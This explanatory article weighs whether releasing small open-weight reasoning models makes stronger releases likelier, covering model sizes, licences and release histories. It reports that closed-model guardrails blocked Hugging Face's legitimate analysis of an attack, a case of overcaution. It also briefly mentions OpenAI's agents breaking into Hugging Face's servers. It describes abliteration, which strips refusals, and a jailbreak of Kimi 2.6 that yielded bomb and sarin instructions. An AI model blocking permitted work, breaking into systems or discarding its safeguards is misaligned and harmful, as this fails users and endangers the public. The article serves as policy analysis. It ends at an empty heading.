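# Small open reasoning models and the case for and against releasing stronger ones

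## What is an open-weight reasoning model, and what is being asked about small ones?

An open-weight reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes them as billions of parameters that represent the model's knowledge. Together with some fairly standard software, they make up the model. Users of a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude never get the weights. They send text to the company's service and read the reply.

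Meta, OpenAI and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have published open-weight models, and some of these are small enough to run on a laptop. The small ones raise an odd safety question, because releasing one could be harmless in itself and still make a later, more dangerous release more likely.

Most such models are not "open source" in the strict sense, though people often call them that. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term for models whose makers also publish the training data and code, so that others can replicate and study the work. The OLMo models, which he helped build, meet this definition, while Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's models do not. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall somewhere between, since NVIDIA published much but not all of their data.

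OpenAI's open models and DeepSeek's have permissive licences that let anyone use, change and sell them, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 licence requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to the model. CBS News says Kimi can count as both open-weight and open source, while Lambert thinks K3's licence means it isn't open source. The distinction between open-weight and open source hardly matters for misuse, because someone who wants to do harm with a model needs its weights but not its training data.

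### Reasoning, and what it does for a small model

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and can try another approach when one fails, whereas older language models began their answer at once. Fortune (2026) explained the difference this way when Meta introduced its first reasoning model. OpenAI had brought the technique to market in 2024 with a closed model called o1, according to Built In.

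Longer reasoning has a large but uneven effect on small models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models that users can set to low, medium or high reasoning effort. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, solved 37.1% of the problems at low effort and 91.7% at high effort, nearly matching the 92.5% reached by gpt-oss-120b, which is almost six times the size. To do so, it used an average of more than 20,000 tokens, or word fragments, per problem.

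It did not do so on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The small model went from 56.8% to 71.5%, while the large one reached 80.1%. OpenAI attributes the small model's shortfall on such knowledge-heavy tests to its size. Taken at face value, OpenAI's own measurements suggest that a model's size is a poor guide to how well it reasons but a better guide to how much it knows. A dangerous task may require either reasoning or knowledge.

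### What counts as small

Developers give two figures for a model's size. Total parameters are all the weights the model stores, and active parameters are the share it uses for each token it produces. The two figures differ in models that use a design called mixture of experts, as most recent large models do. In gpt-oss-20b, the layers that hold most of the weights each contain 32 blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router picks four of them and leaves the rest idle. The model needs enough memory for all its parameters, since any expert may be used next. The number of active parameters determines how much computing each token takes, and so roughly how fast the model runs.

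Three models released between August 2025 and October 2026 show how widely these models range in size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is the smallest. The parameter counts for Meta's Muse Spark Open come from a post by the company's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Those for the largest model come from its developer's model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The percentages were calculated by simple division.

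| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |

OpenAI got gpt-oss-20b into 16 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary laptops have, partly by storing most of the weights in a compressed format of 4.25 bits each. The file comes to 12.8 gibibytes. (A gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte.)

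Muse Spark Open needs about a terabyte of memory, some sixty times as much. Meta adapted it to run on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each. It would also run on four with 256 gigabytes each, which Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) estimates would cost roughly $38,000. A small company or a determined individual with savings could afford that, but most hobbyists could not.

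Kimi K3 is a data-centre model. Its 2.8 trillion weights alone take up about 1.5 terabytes, even though Moonshot AI stores them in a four-bit format. Dell's catalogue of compatible models pairs it with a server built around NVIDIA's B300 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. The cloud company Hyperstack says Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators to serve it efficiently.

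"Small" mostly refers to who can run a model at home, more than to the model's ability, and the level of ability it implies changes over time. OpenAI says gpt-oss-20b performs at about the level of o3-mini on common benchmarks, and o3-mini was a closed reasoning model that the company was selling access to in early 2025.

### What a developer gives up when it publishes the weights

Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. This takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing on NVIDIA's H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b and nearly ten times less to train gpt-oss-20b, and anyone can download either model for free. Companies fine-tune open models for their own line of business, such as marketing or online sales. Fine-tuning can also give a model a harmful skill or stop it from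 refusing harmful requests, and OpenAI acknowledges both uses in its model card.

The release is also permanent. OpenAI wrote that once the weights are out, it can neither add protections nor revoke access. Deleting the file from a download site doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A licence helps only a little. Lambert notes that Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma models allowed the company to restrict use remotely, but Google can't use a contract to switch off a program on a machine it doesn't control. Lambert adds that many such terms have never been tested in court. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after launch can withdraw a closed model the same day but can't withdraw an open one, so the developer of an open model has to find such abilities before release.

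The developer also cannot see what people do with an open-weight model on their own hardware, and has no account to ban if they misuse it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some users had worked with Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It knew because their requests passed through its service. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News points out that this kind of oversight would have been much harder if the same people had been running an open-weight model on their own hardware.

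The developer of a closed service usually trains the model to refuse certain requests and adds filters that check what goes in and comes out. The filters are not part of the weights, and OpenAI warns companies using its open models that they may have to build replacements. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who downloads the model can change them. One popular method, "abliteration", edits a model so that it stops refusing altogether. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 results for the word, though the same base model may well appear many times. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open weights, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*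 (2026). That training may slow an attacker down, but its effects are also stored in weights that the attacker can change.

A model's safeguards can sometimes be bypassed without changing its weights. Mindgard got an earlier Moonshot AI model, Kimi 2.6, to produce instructions for making bombs and the nerve agent sarin by tampering with its standing instructions and making it respond as if it were in a test environment. Mindgard sells protection against such attacks, and CBS News does not report that anyone checked whether the bomb and sarin instructions would work. Prompting can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, as Garraghan concedes, but the companies behind those models have a chance to notice and fix the weakness.

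Small open-weight models are harder to monitor for abuse than large ones. Few people can run Kimi K3 themselves, so most who want a model of that size will rent it from a hosting company, which could in principle watch for abuse and cut a customer off, much as Anthropic did. No company can do this when someone runs a small model on their own laptop. However, a small model is likely to be less capable of harm than a giant one released at the same time.

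These same properties are why people want open models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their guardrails blocked its analysis of the attack as if it were an attack, so it used open-weight models instead. According to Lambert, the motives of people who support openness include scientific understanding and the worry that a few companies will end up controlling a very powerful technology. A model that its maker could recall, monitor and lock would not serve either purpose nearly as well.

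### How the question arose

OpenAI released GPT-2, an open language model, in 2019. After that, it kept its main models closed and released only side projects openly, such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave safety as the main reason.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, a month after releasing V3, a strong general model. R1 showed users its chain of thought, which OpenAI's reasoning models largely hid at the time. R1 was also cheap, and Andy Thurai, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *With Llama 4, Meta ups stakes in open model race*, said DeepSeek had produced a model that was "cheaper, faster, more efficient and available for free".

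Within weeks, a Reddit user asked Altman during a question-and-answer session on the site whether OpenAI would release model weights. Altman replied that the company was discussing it. He said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the company's highest priority (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead* reports that, in the same session, he predicted OpenAI would keep making better models but hold a smaller lead than before.

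On 18 February 2025, Sam Altman ran a public poll on X asking which model would be more useful as OpenAI's next open-source project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025). The options were an "o3-mini level model", fairly small but still needing GPUs (the graphics chips that most AI software runs on), and "the best phone-sized model we can do". The o3-mini option was ahead with about twelve hours left to vote.

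Both options assumed a release. Altman asked his followers about size and usefulness, and gave them no option to reject both. By early April OpenAI had announced that an open model would arrive within months, as PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* noted. OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models in August.

### Two questions in one

The safety worry about a model like the one in the poll has two parts, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to both.

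One part of the question is whether the small model is itself dangerous. The useful measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. A model that runs on a laptop and can explain some dangerous chemistry adds little risk if a dozen free models explain it equally well. Developers can test for this kind of danger before release. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes two such tests. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's threshold for "High" biological, chemical or cyber capability. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI concluded that the answer to both was no.

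The other part of the question is whether releasing the small model changes what the same company or its competitors release next. Neither of OpenAI's tests measures this, and no test on a set of weights could, because the answer depends on whether executives later choose to publish a stronger model, how rivals respond, and whether governments set rules. No release can be undone, so each one adds to the models in circulation, even if the company later regrets it and withholds the next.

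It is hard to establish whether one release in such a series caused another, as the origin of Altman's poll shows. Soon after DeepSeek published R1, Altman was talking about a new open-source strategy for OpenAI. The Decoder said only that DeepSeek may have influenced OpenAI's thinking, and noted that as early as May 2023 Altman had expected a close race between open and closed models. OpenAI might have returned to open weights anyway, perhaps a year later or with a different model. Anyone who says that a small release led to a larger one has to show that the larger one would not have happened anyway.

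## Why might a small open release make a stronger one more likely, or less?

A small open release could lead to a stronger one in several ways, but there are some decent reasons to expect the opposite. Most arguments on both sides are about incentives, and there is little evidence for them.

### How one release could lead to a stronger one

The most obvious way a small open release could lead to a stronger one is through pressure from users. Programmers build products on a free model, the model falls behind, and they ask its maker for a new one. Refusing is riskier for a company that has already published weights than for one that never has, because it annoys people who depend on the company's model and can switch to a rival's open one. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, one trader commenting on *If OpenAI open-sources o3-mini, will it open-source an even more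 powerful model* thought users would never stop asking OpenAI for a better model and that the company would give in ("they will fold").

In early 2025, Altman indicated that OpenAI might release a mini version of each successive generation of its models, according to the text of the same Manifold question. That policy would have made such expectations official. Every model in the series could be small, but each would still be stronger than the last.

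OpenAI's history suggests that a company can resist pressure from users to keep releasing open models, since it kept its main language models closed for six years after GPT-2. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, had predicted in a 2016 email, later made public by OpenAI, that the organisation would become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI (Fortune, 2024). But few businesses depended on GPT-2, so OpenAI lost little by ending open releases. A company whose open model runs inside thousands of products would probably find it harder to do the same.

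Rivals may also answer one open release with another. State of AI, a yearly review of the field written by investors, describes how DeepSeek's R1 could spread among developers worldwide without a sales channel of its own. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, and two months later the American start-up Reflection AI raised $2 billion. These events look like a chain of replies, but the review also points to an America-first turn in US policy and a growing supply of Chinese open models, which could have produced both American events even if R1 in particular hadn't mattered much. The investors had also predicted a return to open models and were explaining why, so they had some reason to see a pattern.

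Private messages from 2022 are better evidence that some of OpenAI's leaders felt pressure from rivals' releases. Heath published them in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, drawing on the court record of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Sutskever, then chief scientist, worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and wasn't going far enough "to really hurt stability", meaning Stability AI, the company behind the open image generator Stable Diffusion. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, wanted to set standards for a fast-growing group of developers, which she thought would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing something out within a couple of weeks just because they had heard that Stability was about to open-source a similar model.

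Open models also give other companies a stake in the next release. Hosting companies rent the models out, chip makers sell the hardware they run on, and start-ups build on them. In 2026 Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Intel, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and over a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. Astral Codex Ten, which is neutral on open weights, thinks the coalition is so strong that any attempt to ban open models before they do serious harm would fail.

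One more small open model adds a few supporters to a lobby for open weights that exists without it. NVIDIA and Intel would want to sell chips even if OpenAI had not published gpt-oss, and Hugging Face hosted open models long before then. OpenAI's signature may matter more than most, though, because opponents of open weights could cite it as an ally in the years when it kept its models closed.

A first release also gives a company practice. Its lawyers have to settle on a licence, its engineers have to get the model running on other people's machines, and its safety staff have to work out what to test. OpenAI can reuse much of its fine-tuning test for gpt-oss on a successor, so the second release should be cheaper and quicker. But because the test is published, outsiders can hold OpenAI to it. That probably makes it more awkward to release a stronger model that fails, since OpenAI would have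 to withhold it or explain in public why it was going ahead.

### Do open releases speed up AI for everyone?

A small release could also lead to a stronger open model by helping other developers learn how to build one. Some critics go further and claim that open releases speed up the development of advanced AI, both open and closed.

Part of their case is that many more people can improve a model when anyone can examine and modify it. After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, outside researchers built ControlNet, which lets a user specify the pose or layout of a picture, and hobbyists found ways to merge several fine-tuned models into one. People have also merged open language models and used them to try out new kinds of agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps. The other part is that better tools lead to more profitable products, which attract more investment,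 which pays for bigger models.

In his complaint against OpenAI, which HackerNoon reposted, Musk says the company released GPT-2 in the hope that it would "be useful to developers of future powerful models". He also says that communities sprang up to extend the language model OpenAI had described in 2018. This is one side's account, and Musk was using these examples to show the benefits of openness. But they also support the critics' claim, because the critics fear work that helps people build powerful models.

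The usual reply is that weights reveal less than people think, because they show a model's architecture (how its layers fit together) but not the data or training methods that made it good. Leading laboratories probably learned little from the weights of Meta's Llama or xAI's Grok. Most useful work on agents needs only paid access to a closed model, so it would have happened without open weights. Open weights also help safety research, perhaps more than they help capabilities research, because much safety research checks the properties of finished models, while capabilities research is mostly about how to train better ones.

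The Astral Codex Ten blogger was among several people who objected when OpenAI announced its plan to be open. They imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak, allowing anyone who had it to become their own frontier laboratory. He thinks the world has turned out less frightening than that, because people can use an open model but can't improve on it.

The claim that people "can't improve on it" is too strong, because fine-tuning improves models at particular tasks, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can pass skill on to a new model. But neither gives a laptop owner the computing power to train a frontier model, and the reply seems right about a small model that trails the frontier and is released as weights alone. The reply is weaker when the developer also publishes its training methods, as DeepSeek did with R1. The investment argument is harder to settle.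 A popular free model may bring money into the field, or it may take sales from companies that would have spent the money on bigger models.

Many people who worry about open weights accept most of this reply. They object that developers keep releasing models without saying at what level of ability they would stop. If that is the problem, a small release does harm by making open publication the default, regardless of what anyone learns from the model.

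### How a small release could make a stronger one less likely

A small open release may make a stronger one less likely by giving most people what they need. Those who want an assistant that works offline and keeps their documents private don't necessarily need the best model. A second commenter on the Manifold question said they would use a very good model of under 8 billion parameters "for everything". If most of the demand for open weights is like this, a company can meet it with small models and keep its large ones for paying customers. It then has a commercial reason not to release a stronger model for free, because that model would compete with the product it sells. But people tend to expect more as closed models improve, and a small model would never have satisfied some users, such as companies that want to run their own frontier-level system.

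A small release could also discourage competitors. Altman made this case to OpenAI's board in an email of 1 October 2022, which came out in Musk's lawsuit (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wanted to build a language model that would run on consumer hardware and be roughly as capable as GPT-3, the closed model OpenAI had introduced in 2020. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

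A start-up that hopes to make its name with an open model has to tell investors what it will offer that nobody else does. That is much harder if OpenAI already gives away a model of the same quality, and without funding the start-up can't train its first model, let alone a stronger second one. The email is good evidence that Altman put this forward as a reason for a small release, since he was writing privately to the board that oversaw him. But it doesn't show that the plan would have discouraged rivals, and OpenAI released no such model at the time to test it. The lawsuit didn't test his reasoning either. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict.

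The argument also has a gap, because Altman wrote about discouraging *similarly* powerful models, not stronger ones. A rival who finds that a GPT-3-level model is already free could give up, or could release a stronger open model to stand out, in which case the attempt at deterrence would have backfired. Developers kept publishing stronger open models after DeepSeek gave away R1, which doesn't look like strong deterrence. Still, some deterrence could have gone unnoticed, because start-ups that never got funding leave no trace.

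A modest open model might also make a stronger release less likely by doing enough visible harm that governments or developers stop before a much more dangerous model comes out. Astral Codex Ten makes this argument in advising against campaigning for a ban now. The blogger expects criminals to use open models for hacking, perhaps causing billions of dollars in damage, and expects governments to react, or overreact. He thinks the same would hold for biological attacks, because AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. He imagines an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one and leads to an immediate ban.

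He thinks the best counterargument is that there may be no warning. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short time between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should be enough to get people's attention.

A small open release can warn people about stronger ones only if it does some harm and somebody traces that harm to an open model. Tracing it is difficult when the attacker ran the model on a private laptop. If several releases in a row are harmless, people may assume the next one will be too. So anyone who defends a small release can hardly argue both that it can do no harm and that its harms will alert everyone in time.

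### Two hundred imaginary companies

According to his email, Altman wanted to release a small model partly because he expected a rival to release one. The same pressure might later have pushed OpenAI to publish a large model, and an outsider who saw the two releases might have mistakenly concluded that the first had led to the second.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 200 companies each decide whether to release a small open model and whether to release a large one. Half of them face strong open competition. In that half, each company releases a small model with probability 0.8 and a large one with probability 0.6. In the other half, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Apart from the effect of competition, the two decisions have nothing to do with each other, so a company that has just published a small model is no more and no less likely to publish a large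 one. On average, the numbers come out like this:

| Competition | Small model released? | Companies | Of these, released a large model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Strong | No | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Weak | Yes | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Weak | No | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Someone who couldn't see the competition would find that 50 of the 100 companies that released a small model also released a large one, compared with only 20 of the 100 that released no small model. This gap appears even though the small releases have no effect. Competition leads to large releases, and 80 of the companies with a small model faced strong competition, while only 20 of those without one did.

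A small release could even make a large one less likely, perhaps because it satisfies demand. Suppose that under strong competition, 55% of companies with a small model go on to release a large one, against 70% of those without, and that under weak competition the figures are 5% and 15%. The outsider would then count 45 large releases among the 100 companies with a small model (44 plus 1) and 26 among the 100 without (14 plus 12), so small releases would still seem to encourage large ones even though they prevented some.

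The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that real small releases are harmless or helpful. But they show that a list of companies that released a small open model and then a bigger one can't establish that the first release made the second more likely, however long the list is, because it would look much the same if the small releases had no effect.

### What a prediction market can and cannot add

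The Manifold question mentioned earlier covered nearly the whole worry. It asked whether OpenAI, if it released the weights of a model based on o3-mini, would then release a broadly more powerful open model before July 2026. In May 2026, traders put the chance at 66%.

That number is essentially one person's guess. Only two people had traded, using 42 units of the site's play money between them, and the one who predicted that OpenAI would fold had put in 40. Manifold had shown the same 66%, the same two traders and the same total in October 2025, so there is no sign that anyone had traded in between, although OpenAI's first open reasoning models had been out for months by then.

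Manifold's *When will OpenAI release an open source model* drew more interest, with 36 traders and 7,251 units of play money. In April 2025 its traders put the chance of a release before September at 87%, a sensible forecast given that OpenAI published gpt-oss in August. But they put the chance of a release before November at only 84%, which is inconsistent because any release before September is also a release before November.

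The o3-mini question also had a condition that was hard to judge. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-20b with o3-mini but did not present it as a version of that model, so a strict reader could say the condition was never met. A generous reader could count gpt-oss-20b and then point to gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning State of AI puts near that of o4-mini, o3-mini's successor. But OpenAI released both gpt-oss models on the same day, so it would be odd to say that it "went on" to release the larger one. A yes on those grounds would not show whether the smaller model led to a stronger release.

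Even a busy market with clear terms would not have answered the causal question. Traders were predicting whether a large release would follow a small one, and pressure from competitors can make that likely even if the small release has no effect. For one of the 200 imaginary companies, a perfectly informed trader would have put the chance at 50%. A second market on what OpenAI would do if it released no small model would help a little, but in the example the two markets would be at 50% and 20%, and the 30-point gap would give no information about cause.

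### Telling a cause from a shared cause

Comparing companies under similar competitive pressure would help. In the first version of the example, the gap disappears within the group under strong competition and within the group under weak competition. If a gap remained among real companies under similar pressure, that would be better evidence that small releases make stronger ones more likely. But there are few developers of large models, and there is no agreed measure of the pressure on each. Competition also isn't the only possible shared cause. A company may publish both small and large models because its chief executive believes in openness, or because its government rewards it for doing so.

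An involuntary release would be more informative. If someone leaked a company's small model, or a court forced the company to publish it, the release would have nothing to do with competition or with anyone's beliefs. In the first version of the example, 35% of companies would release a large model after such an event, the same share as among all 200. A clearly higher share would suggest that having a small model in circulation makes a large release more likely, although it might miss the effects of choosing openness and practising it.

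Internal records could also help, especially their dates. If a company decided to publish its large model before the small one came out, the small release can't have caused that decision. If the decision came later, and the board papers mention users asking for a successor or how smoothly the first launch went, that would be evidence of a causal effect. Papers that mention only a competitor's new model would suggest a shared cause. Such papers usually stay private, but Musk's lawsuit made some of OpenAI's public more than three years after Altman and his colleagues wrote them.

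Outsiders would learn most from a case in which a company released a small open model under competitive pressure, then released a stronger one after that pressure had faded. If competition had driven both decisions, the second release should have become less likely. The company might well release the stronger model anyway if the first release had created expectations, allies and habits.

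## What did developers release after their smaller open models?

Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai each followed an open-weight model with a stronger one. OpenAI, whose plans started the debate, had not announced a stronger general-purpose open model by 10 November 2026, fifteen months after gpt-oss.

### OpenAI: two models at once, then a long gap

In April 2025 Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, explained why the company was planning an open model (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said start-ups and developers had told OpenAI they wanted to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. He also said demand to run models everywhere was growing as the models improved. If demand was growing in this way, one release would not satisfy it for long.

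On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and the stronger gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model roughly matched the o3-mini option in Altman's February poll. The larger one has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. OpenAI reported that it came close to o4-mini on core reasoning tests and beat it on competition mathematics and health questions. OpenAI's first open reasoning release therefore included a model stronger than the one named in the poll, before anyone had used the smaller model or asked for a successor.

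Sam Altman described the gpt-oss release as the result of "billions of dollars of research" (Fortune, 2025), but OpenAI still kept its best models closed. It trained the gpt-oss models with techniques informed by o3 and other advanced internal systems, which it did not release. The open models handle only text, and OpenAI pointed customers who wanted images or built-in tools to its paid service.

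OpenAI's later open models were specialised tools rather than stronger general models. In October 2025, OpenAI released two versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to sort messages according to the developer's own safety policy (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). In 2026, it added a model that finds personal information in text so that users can remove it on their own machines (LLM Reference, *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI*).

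In April 2026 OpenAI still described gpt-oss-120b on Hugging Face as its most advanced open model, and in July State of AI called gpt-oss the most capable open-weight release from a major US laboratory. Between July and early November OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and several cheaper GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, none of them open-weight. OpenAI's *Product News and Updates*, which runs to 10 November, includes a cybersecurity model and a new image model but no open-weight model. OpenAI could have put a minor model on Hugging Face without including it in these announcements. But a model clearly stronger than gpt-oss-120b would have attracted a lot of attention, and Lambert's October 2026 timeline of key open-weight models lists only gpt-oss for OpenAI.

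This gap is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that once a company starts publishing weights, it can't stop. The Manifold question's July deadline passed without the stronger model that its two traders had thought likely. Altman had an early idea of a mini version for each generation, but OpenAI moved on to GPT-6 without releasing one as open weights.

A lack of users doesn't explain the absence of a successor either. In April 2026 Hugging Face's counters showed 7.35 million downloads for gpt-oss-20b and 4.34 million for gpt-oss-120b, compared with roughly 43,000 and 50,000 for the two safety versions. Downloads are a crude measure of use because automated systems fetch the same file many times, but they suggest that many people would have welcomed a successor.

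OpenAI may have judged a stronger open model unsafe, or it may have worried about losing sales of its cheaper closed models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which it sells at a fifth of Astra's price per token. The successor may also be late. Fifteen months is a long time in this industry, but OpenAI took six years to follow GPT-2 with gpt-oss, so a release in 2027 would support this last explanation.

### Meta: open, closed and open again

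Meta published the first LLaMA in February 2023, Llama 2 that July, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The versions linked in Lambert's timeline grew from 65 billion to 405 billion parameters in seventeen months. Each new model was open, and Meta had no separate line of stronger, closed language models.

The first sign of a change came in April 2025, when Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, but only previewed a larger one called Behemoth. According to PYMNTS, Meta described Behemoth as its most powerful model yet and as a teacher for the new ones, meaning that it was using distillation to pass skill from an unreleased model to the released ones.

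A year later, Meta moved away from open weights, at least for a while. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. People could use it through Meta's own apps, but only selected partners could build on it. Fortune noted that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the models of Meta's rivals, which any developer can pay to use.

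Meta's decision bears on the argument that users can force a company to keep releasing open models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had claimed a billion downloads for Llama by March 2025, so few companies had more people waiting for their next open model. Meta still did not release the weights of its best model. The Decoder pointed to the company's enormous spending on data centres and staff, which would eventually have to pay for itself. But Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said at the time that the company had "plans to open-source future versions".

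On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small family of models for laptops, alongside an essay by Zuckerberg in favour of open models. *Meta Teases Upcoming Release of Open Weights for Muse Spark*, on the little-known site 0dev, gives the size as 30 billion parameters, which is plausible for a laptop model but unconfirmed. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta also promised that day to open its more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, "in the next few weeks".

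A little over nine weeks later, Meta announced three models in one week. On Monday 12 October it unveiled two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it claimed matched the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. On Thursday 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which accepts text, images, sound and video and replies in text. Meta built the open model on Muse Spark 1.2 and said the open model had passed the company's release criteria.

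Meta makes its main claim in the title of *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Lambert (2026), an outside observer, agreed in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. He called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" and estimated that the week's releases had cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models by about half.

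In August 2026, Meta released Glimmer, an open model that runs on a laptop, and two months later it opened Muse Spark 1.2, which needs a terabyte of memory. The dates don't support the idea that the first release caused the second, although the sequence looks like escalation. On the day it launched Glimmer, Meta had already promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, so Glimmer's success or requests from its users can't have prompted that decision. Wang had spoken of opening later versions four months before the launch.

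Glimmer could still have made it harder for Meta to break its promise. The years of Llama releases may also have mattered more than Glimmer, because they gave Meta a reputation and a following that it wanted to win back. Outsiders can't easily check either possibility.

### The Chinese series

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) seem to have released increasingly strong models most steadily. DeepSeek published V2 in May 2024, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and had reached its V4 series by the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI went from Kimi K2 in July 2025 to Kimi K3 in July 2026. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August.

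Z.ai released models at shorter and shorter intervals, but this doesn't show that each release sped up the next. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 appear from their version numbers to be revisions of GLM-5, and a revision takes less work than a new generation.

All three companies had released smaller models before these. Zhipu released ChatGLM-6B, which it designed for consumer hardware, in March 2023. DeepSeek released DeepSeek Coder that November, in sizes from about 1.3 billion to 33 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI released the 16-billion-parameter Moonlight in February 2025. A young company would probably train small models before large ones anyway, so this order is weak evidence that releasing the small models led to the later releases. The larger models are better evidence about whether a company that publishes a strong model will publish the next one too, and so far these three have.

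They also seem to hold back less than the American companies do. Lambert dates Kimi K3 to 16 July and GLM-5.3 to 18 August, and wrote in mid-October that the industry was wondering where the two companies had been since. That suggests neither had released anything newer, open or closed, so their best public models were probably the ones anyone could download. They may have had stronger unreleased models, as most developers do before a launch.

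State of AI attributes open releases by American laboratories to distribution and politics. Open weights attract developers and spread a country's technical standards abroad, and in exchange the company accepts losing some of its lead. A similar tradeoff could appeal to a Chinese company with few overseas customers, whether or not it has already released a smaller model.

### Where the licences tightened

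Some developers attached more conditions as their models grew stronger. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence in June 2026, but two months later released GLM-5.3 under its own licence, which requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold. Lambert groups this condition with limits based on revenue.

Meta also licensed its small and large models differently. It released Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Muse Spark Open has a custom licence, which Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* describes. A business that, with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model. Developers may still use Muse Spark Open to distil smaller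 models or train their own variants.

Moonshot AI set the limit for Kimi K3 at $20 million as well. It also requires products with more than 100 million users, or more than $20 million a month in revenue, to display the model's name. Lambert says branding rules like this one have rarely stuck.

Other developers, though, used permissive licences. DeepSeek kept to the MIT licence, and OpenAI used Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss and its specialised successors. Google replaced the restrictive terms of its earlier Gemma models with Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4.

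The new conditions mostly protect revenue. The $20 million limit stops a cloud company from building a business on Meta's model without paying, but it doesn't apply to a criminal with a few computers, who would ignore it anyway. The review for GLM-5.3 does concern security, but it applies to very large companies, which are not the most likely attackers.

These terms could help with safety. Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 will rent it from a hosting company, and a developer that has to sign a contract with each large host could require the host to watch for misuse. Nothing in the terms described here shows that Moonshot AI or Meta makes hosts do this.

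The revenue limits could also make strong open releases more likely. A company that releases its weights under the MIT licence earns nothing when someone else charges for access to the model. If it can charge the biggest hosts, it loses less by publishing and has less reason to keep the next model closed. So a stricter licence doesn't necessarily mean that a developer is becoming more reluctant to release.

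### Escalation, reversal or a steady distance?

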